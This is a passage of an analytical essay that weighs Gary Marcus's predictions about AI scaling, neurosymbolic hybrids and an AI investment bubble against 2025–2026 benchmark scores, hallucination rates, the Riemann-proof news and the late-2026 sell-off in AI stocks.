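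By then OpenAI had found another way to improve its models. Its o1 model, released in September 2024, works through a problem in writing before it answers. To train such a model, developers give it problems whose answers they can check and reinforce the reasoning that leads to correct answers. The model can then use more computing power on harder questions by writing more steps. In the same February 2025 article, Marcus agreed that this would help for a while on some problems. He doubted that it would work well outside mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and noted that the new models were expensive to run and still made things up.

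OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 after a long wait, and it disappointed many people who had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Within weeks Marcus argued in *How to Rethink A.I.*, an essay in The New York Times, that scaling's run of success was ending. He pointed out that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had 100 times as much training as Grok 2 but was only moderately better. Kaplan's law predicts roughly this, since 100 times as much computing power cuts the loss by about 21 percent. The comparison is rough because the law does not cover training in reasoning.

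Progress doesn't seem to have stalled over 2025 as a whole. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found rapid improvement that year in language, reasoning, programming and mathematics, though it questioned how reliable the tests were. On OSWorld, a test of using a computer for everyday tasks, accuracy rose from about 5 percent in 2024 to 66.3 percent in 2025, according to the online edition, *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). People score about 72 percent on the same test.

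### The evidence in late 2026

Progress since then has been faster still. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles require the solver to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few colored grids, so they bear on Marcus's claim that deep learning struggles with novelty. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

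Humanity's Last Exam tests expert reasoning in many subjects. Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8 percent in *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025). Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 74.2 percent with tools by November 2026.

METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. It reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that this time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on its tasks, which are mostly software. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours for public models, though the later figure comes from newer and harder tasks. METR also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, which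 partly answers Marcus's doubt about reasoning models.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it the next day, as Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

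Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months and that current AI could not have done it alone. He is right that AI didn't do this alone, but close human guidance isn't always necessary. In October, OpenAI had released 377 mathematical results, most from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine article that Torres summarizes.

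Marcus's complaint about reliability has held up better. AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the firm reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, which had almost solved ARC-AGI-2, guessed on 59 percent of the questions it could not answer correctly. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), the firm reported rates of 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

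These rates cover only the questions a model did not answer correctly, so a model that answered 90 percent of questions correctly and guessed on half of the rest would be wrong 5 percent of the time. The low Gemini figures also show that guessing is avoidable in language models. Still, as Marcus said in 2022, making a model more capable does not by itself make it trustworthy.

Stanford's AI100 project, which has a panel of experts assess the field every five years, published its third report in November 2026. According to *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026), the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years but says it is running into limits on data and computing power, which has shifted attention toward reasoning. The panel expects the next phase to depend on better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason, according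 to *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026). It also calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented, so scaling can run into limits while progress continues.

Marcus's forecast of a stall has failed. His claim that scaling alone would not suffice looks right if "scaling" means what it did in 2022, which was larger training runs in predicting text. It looks weaker if the term includes the computing power that models now use for reasoning. Developers are now scaling that too, and the models are still deep neural networks.

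### Whether today's systems are hybrids

Marcus also argued in 2025, in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, that the progress came from the hybrids he had recommended. Today's models write and run code, search databases and use proof checkers, all of which are symbolic programs. He titled his newsletter post about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, "The biggest advance in AI since the LLM."

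Marcus deserves some credit for urging researchers in 2022 to combine neural networks with symbols, which Hinton had compared to the aether, a substance physicists once wrongly believed filled space. The idea still has prominent opponents, including Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, who thinks that adding a hand-crafted symbolic part is "probably a mistake," according to Scientific American. Yet mathematicians can trust the Riemann proof before anyone understands it because Lean, a symbolic program, has checked it.

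Marcus's definition of a hybrid is a problem because it covers so much. He wrote in 2022 that any system using both symbols and neural networks is a hybrid. LaMDA, which he had cited as evidence of what was wrong with the field, would qualify because it used a calculator. He also wrote that "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid," so the definition applies whether engineers build in the symbols or a network learns to use them. He can therefore count a model in his favor whether it needs outside tools or learns to reason without them.

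In the same article, he drew a distinction that is easier to test. Some systems, such as programming languages, have symbol manipulation built in, some can learn it, and some cannot fully learn it from any amount of training. He thought the deep-learning systems of 2022 seemed to belong to the third group, and mentioned that Google's Minerva struggled to multiply four-digit numbers. A neural network that learned to do this kind of reasoning reliably without tools would count against that judgment, even if Marcus still called the result a hybrid.

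The International Mathematical Olympiad has provided something close to such a test. In July 2024 AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, two Google DeepMind systems that Marcus cited as examples of neurosymbolic AI, reached silver-medal standard. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in the formal language Lean. A year later Google DeepMind announced that a version of Gemini, its general language model, had reached gold-medal standard while working entirely in ordinary language. Contest problems are a narrow sample of reasoning, but Gemini's result is strong evidence that a neural network can learn to reason much better than Marcus expected.

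Developers could also test the same model with and without tools. Claude scored 74.2 percent on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, so symbolic programs may account for some of the rise from 8 percent. But in today's agents, the neural network decides which tool to use, writes the code and interprets the result. That is a larger role than Marcus predicted in 2022, when he wrote that deep learning would turn out to be "only a tiny part" of trustworthy AI.

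Marcus did set one standard in advance that does not depend on what counts as a hybrid. Since 2014 he has proposed testing whether an AI system can watch a film and explain why the characters act as they do or why a line is funny. He told Hoffmann that he would be "genuinely impressed" by a system that could do this with new films as reliably as an ordinary viewer.

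## Whether the money has been withdrawn

From 2023 Marcus argued that AI companies would not earn back what they were spending, and that investors would eventually notice and stop funding them. These financial forecasts don't depend on his claim about a wall.

### Marcus's forecasts and their dates

In August 2023 Marcus published an essay asking what would happen if generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code, turned out to be a "dud." He explained his reasoning in his next article and restated it in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026). He argued that the developers were all using similar techniques and training data, so none of them could stay ahead for long. OpenAI would lose its lead because nobody would have a technical "moat," an advantage that rivals can't copy. With similar products to choose from, customers would look for a lower price, and price wars would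 follow. Training and running the models would still be expensive, so little profit would be left.

Marcus thinks this has largely happened. He wrote in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had never been demonstrably profitable, except for one quarter at Anthropic that he attributed to heavy subsidies from Elon Musk. The argument is weakest in moving from price wars to missing profits, because a developer can cut prices and still make money if its running costs fall as fast, and lower prices may bring in more customers. Training costs are harder to avoid, because a developer that stops training new models soon falls behind.

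This argument doesn't show when investors will lose patience, but Marcus gave dates anyway. In August 2024 he sent WIRED an essay predicting that the bubble would collapse in 2025. Days later, in *Why the collapse of the Generative AI bubble may be imminent*, he wrote that he had the year wrong and that a collapse "in a financial sense" was likely before the end of 2024. He expected the technology to survive, but he also expected investors to pay less and companies worth billions to fold. He asked readers to trust him because his earlier predictions had come true, but the ones he listed were mostly about the models' mistakes. Being right about those is weak evidence that he could predict when a market would fall.

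No collapse came in 2024 or 2025. In August 2025 Marcus told Fortune "We are off the cliff," comparing the market to the cartoon coyote who hangs in midair before he falls. *'It's almost tragic'* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported his rough calculation. OpenAI had taken in $1 billion in July, a rate of about $12 billion a year. Marcus guessed that it had half the market, so he estimated the whole sector's revenue at about $25 billion a year. Investors valued nearly 500 AI startups at a combined $2.7 trillion, more than 100 times that revenue. The ratio is alarming, but it doesn't account for growth. By the end of November 2026, OpenAI's annualized revenue alone was about $50 billion, twice his estimate for the sector.

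Marcus made a more specific prediction in September 2025, when he called the excitement over a deal between OpenAI and Oracle, a software and cloud-computing company, "peak bubble." Oracle's shares had fallen about 61 percent by November 16, 2026, according to his *Game over, man* (2026). His prediction was excellent for Oracle but at least a year early for AI shares in general, since Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, reached its record price in October 2026.

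Marcus wrote in November 2026 that the bubble had finally popped. He also admitted that "hypey valuations persisted a *lot* longer than I expected," and said the hard part had always been guessing when people would notice the bad economics. This explanation is fair, but it means his dates were guesses about crowd psychology, and the argument about moats and prices did not support them.

### Eden's forecast and a 5 percent reply

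In early 2023, William Eden forecast an AI winter in a long Twitter thread on why advanced AI did not worry him. He thought AI was too unreliable for the most valuable work, where being right 99 percent of the time is not enough. He doubted that the computing power available worldwide would grow more than another hundredfold. He also expected thin profits, partly because analysts had told him that a ChatGPT query cost three to five times as much as a Google search.

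An AI governance researcher wrote a detailed reply that spring and put the chance of a winter by 2030 at 5 percent, defining a winter as a fall of at least half in yearly global AI investment. The researcher's cost argument relied on an estimate that computing power per dollar doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a threefold gap would close in about 3.3 years and a fivefold gap in about 4.9, even if the models became no more efficient to run.

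The researcher was more accurate about revenue than about profits. In the reply, the researcher called the $1 billion in revenue that OpenAI reportedly expected for 2024 "staggering," and the company's revenue is now about 50 times that. But the researcher expected ChatGPT and similar products to be profitable within a year or two, which Marcus says has not happened. The researcher also listed a GPT-5 that "turns out not to be that impressive" among the likelier causes of a winter. GPT-5 did disappoint many people, but the big technology companies raised their spending sharply in 2026.

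Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta made about $410 billion in capital expenditures in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). These expenditures are spending on lasting assets, now mostly data centers and chips for these four companies. For 2026, Amazon plans to spend $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (2026). These plans total as much as $740 billion, about 80 percent more than in 2025.

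These figures are a rough proxy for the 5 percent forecast, because they include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and leave out startups, salaries and every other company. Halving the $740 billion would meet the definition of a winter, but the four companies would still be spending $370 billion, only about 10 percent less than in 2025, when Marcus thought AI was in a bubble.

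A proportional test makes sense, even if a return to the 2025 level of spending may sound too mild to call a winter. Chipmakers, builders and lenders have made commitments that assume spending will keep growing, and such a fall would ruin some of them. The forecast remains open until 2030, and one outcome will be weak evidence of whether 5 percent was the right number.

### The sell-off of late 2026

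Nvidia's share price peaked on October 6, 2026. By November 20 it had dropped 47.5 percent, while the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite had lost 17.9 percent and the broader S&P 500 had lost 11.6 percent, according to a chart Axios published with Bomey's *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (2026). Huamani and Madhani's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026) supports the Nvidia figure. It reports a record price of $239.24 and an opening price of $165.57 on November 23 after a 33 percent jump, so the previous close was about $125.

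Prices then recovered part of the loss. *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (Troise, 2026) reported that the last week of November was Wall Street's best in more than a year. The Nasdaq and the S&P 500 were still heading for their worst November since 2008, according to *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (Reuters, 2026).

The Nasdaq fell again on December 4, closing at 24,186.78, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). That was about 12 percent below its October 6 level but about 4 percent above its level at the start of the year, based on the yearly change in ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026). The companies most closely tied to data center construction did much worse than the index. Oracle fell to its lowest price in more than three years, and Nvidia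 was still 43 percent below its record a few days later, according to *Nvidia-Aktie 43% unter Allzeithoch* (2026), a report on a German investor site.

### The causes on offer

Varghese's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* describes Huang resigning on November 12 over a scandal and returning 11 days later. I know of no reporting that confirms these events, and the article may be fiction, so it shouldn't be used to explain a withdrawal of money from AI.

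Nvidia had lost more than $2.5 trillion in market value since October 6, and it regained about $1 trillion on the morning the board took Huang back. That suggests the scandal accounted for at most about 40 percent of the loss. By early December, with Huang still in charge, the share price had fallen from about $167 to about $139, erasing about two-thirds of the rebound. Part of that second drop was also specific to Nvidia, since senators had just questioned Huang about chips that ended up in China.

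The midterm elections of November 3 are another possible cause of the bad month. Democrats won, and voters overwhelmingly backed moratoriums on new data centers. Reuters attributed the bad month to fears of tougher AI regulation and to expectations that interest rates would stay high. Higher rates reduce the value of an AI company because much of that value lies in profits that investors hope to see years from now. A profit of $100 due in ten years is worth about $68 today at an interest rate of 4 percent, and about $61 at 5 percent.

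But AI shares were already falling before the election and the scandal. *Data centre and cloud shares slide amid AI gloom* (Kobie, 2026) reports that shares in data center and cloud companies fell in mid-October after the bank Barclays downgraded them and the research firm Gartner warned about spending on AI infrastructure. On October 30, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly because of the size of the spending plans and partly because of a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel. Investors may have expected the Democrats' victory, but they are unlikely to have expected the scandal.

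The trigger on December 4 was closer to what Marcus had predicted. OpenAI's annualized revenue had not grown in two months and was nearly 20 percent below its target for the quarter, after a muted response to GPT-6.2. The same generation of models almost solved ARC-AGI-2, so a large technical gain did not bring a matching gain in sales. OpenAI's customers may have gone to its competitors, which would fit Marcus's argument about moats. In that case, the shortfall would reflect OpenAI's position more than demand for AI. The Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) describes investors' deeper worry as whether AI can produce enough profit and productivity to justify the money going into it.

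### Nvidia's sales and the spending plans

On November 17, between Huang's departure and his return, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103 percent from a year earlier, and profit of $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Nvidia's revenue is mostly other companies' spending on AI, so this is strong evidence that no funding withdrawal had begun by October 25, when the quarter ended. The figures don't cover November, when share prices fell fastest.

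Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter, up 12 percent, but that quarter is a week longer than usual, according to the summary of the company's filing in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Revenue per week would rise only about 4 percent, compared with 20 percent the quarter before. Nvidia may be forecasting cautiously, and its sales would still be growing. It also raised its supply commitments from $279 billion to $390 billion, which is a sign of confidence, but the commitments would be expensive if orders dried up.

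Nvidia's numbers warrant some caution. American regulators are reportedly examining its accounting, and on December 4 the news site Semafor reported that Nvidia would probably miss the deadline for filing its full quarterly report. Nvidia has also invested in companies that buy its chips, so some of its revenue may be money it gave them. Still, $60.1 billion of the quarter's data center sales were to the largest cloud companies, which report enormous capital spending in their own accounts. The other $47.5 billion were to smaller cloud companies, industry and other businesses. Sales to this group had almost tripled in a year, and some of these buyers depend heavily on credit.

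The largest buyers have not announced cuts. *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon each signalled at the end of October that they would keep spending on data centers and chips. Moadel interpreted signals from Microsoft and Alphabet as a possible pullback in *CoreWeave Sinks 11%, Nebius Tumbles 9%* (24/7 Wall St., 2026), but the published plans for 2026 support Kitson's reading. Any future cuts would also take time to carry out. By late October, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, including leases of up to 30 years, according to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026).

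All of these plans were made before the worst of the sell-off. The companies will probably say more about 2027 when they next report results, early in the new year. Evercore and Bank of America forecast that AI-related capital spending would reach $1 trillion in 2027, but they too did so before November.

Lending has probably tightened, though the evidence is thin. Bomey lists tighter credit among the causes of the sell-off. Marcus repeats a line from Bloomberg that banks were "dumping AI loans" and that buyers of technology bonds were refusing to take more. When a bank sells an existing loan, the borrower keeps the money, but the next loan will cost more. Nscale, which rents out computing power for AI, was also reportedly in trouble because it had committed to more than it could afford. It isn't yet clear whether venture capitalists have cut funding for startups.

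### Who pays now

Before the earlier downturns, much of the money for AI came from governments. Today most of it comes from a few technology companies with large profits from other products. Microsoft, for example, generated almost $183 billion in cash from its operations in its last fiscal year. A company like that can keep paying for AI after outside investors lose interest.

This protection is getting weaker. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, which now includes Musk's xAI, all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, meaning they spent more on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in. Companies that do this have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. Debt makes a downturn more dangerous because a lender who isn't repaid also loses money and may stop lending to others, whereas ending a government grant shrinks the laboratory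 that received it.

Shareholders are still putting in new money. Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on November 19, during the sell-off, in the largest such sale ever. It charged $83 a share. Buyers were clearly nervous. The price reached $115.10 on the first day, closed at $88.91 on the second, and briefly fell below $83 the following week, after Anthropic had received the money.

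Nvidia is an unusual source of funds because it finances some of its own customers. Marcus calls it the "bank" of the boom and expected the funding to stop when Colette Kress, the finance chief, took over from Huang, since The Wall Street Journal had reported that she would limit such deals. Huang's return makes that less certain. This arrangement has no close parallel in the earlier downturns, and it makes the weaker cloud companies dependent on the judgment of a single supplier.

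Customers also provide some of the money, and their share is growing. OpenAI's revenue of $50 billion a year is about four times what it was in July 2025, while capital spending by the four largest companies has nearly doubled. But the dollar gap between revenue and spending has widened. Since customers cover only part of the cost, the boom still depends on the other funders' belief that customers will pay much more later.

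The decision to stop spending is almost as concentrated as it was in the 1970s, since the boards of about five companies control most of the money. These companies compete, and each has reason to fear cutting back alone. If one cut back and suffered no harm, the others would have less reason to continue. Governments can also block the spending by refusing permission to build.

### A crash in share prices and a winter

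A fall in share prices does not directly take money from AI research. When one investor sells Nvidia shares to another at half the old price, Nvidia has as much cash as before. The harm comes later, because a company whose shares have fallen gets less for new ones, lenders grow wary of it, employees who hold its shares are poorer, and its board comes under pressure to spend less. Piekniewski described a similar sequence in 2018.

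Crashes and winters both involve a loss of confidence that spreads from weak companies to sound ones. They differ most in how long they last and how easily they reverse. Nvidia's value rose by a third in one morning because of a decision about one man's job, whereas attendance at AI conferences took about 25 years to recover after 1986. The sell-off of 2026 is two months old, and the largest companies are still increasing their spending.

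A crash can also clear the way for wider use of a technology. John Thornhill of the Financial Times argued in 2025 that investors should expect an AI crash and then a "golden age," drawing on the historian Carlota Perez, who found booms and crashes in every technological revolution since the late 18th century. Her cases, which include railways and personal computers, are all technologies that spread, so they can't show how often a boom and crash are followed by no golden age, as happened with expert systems.
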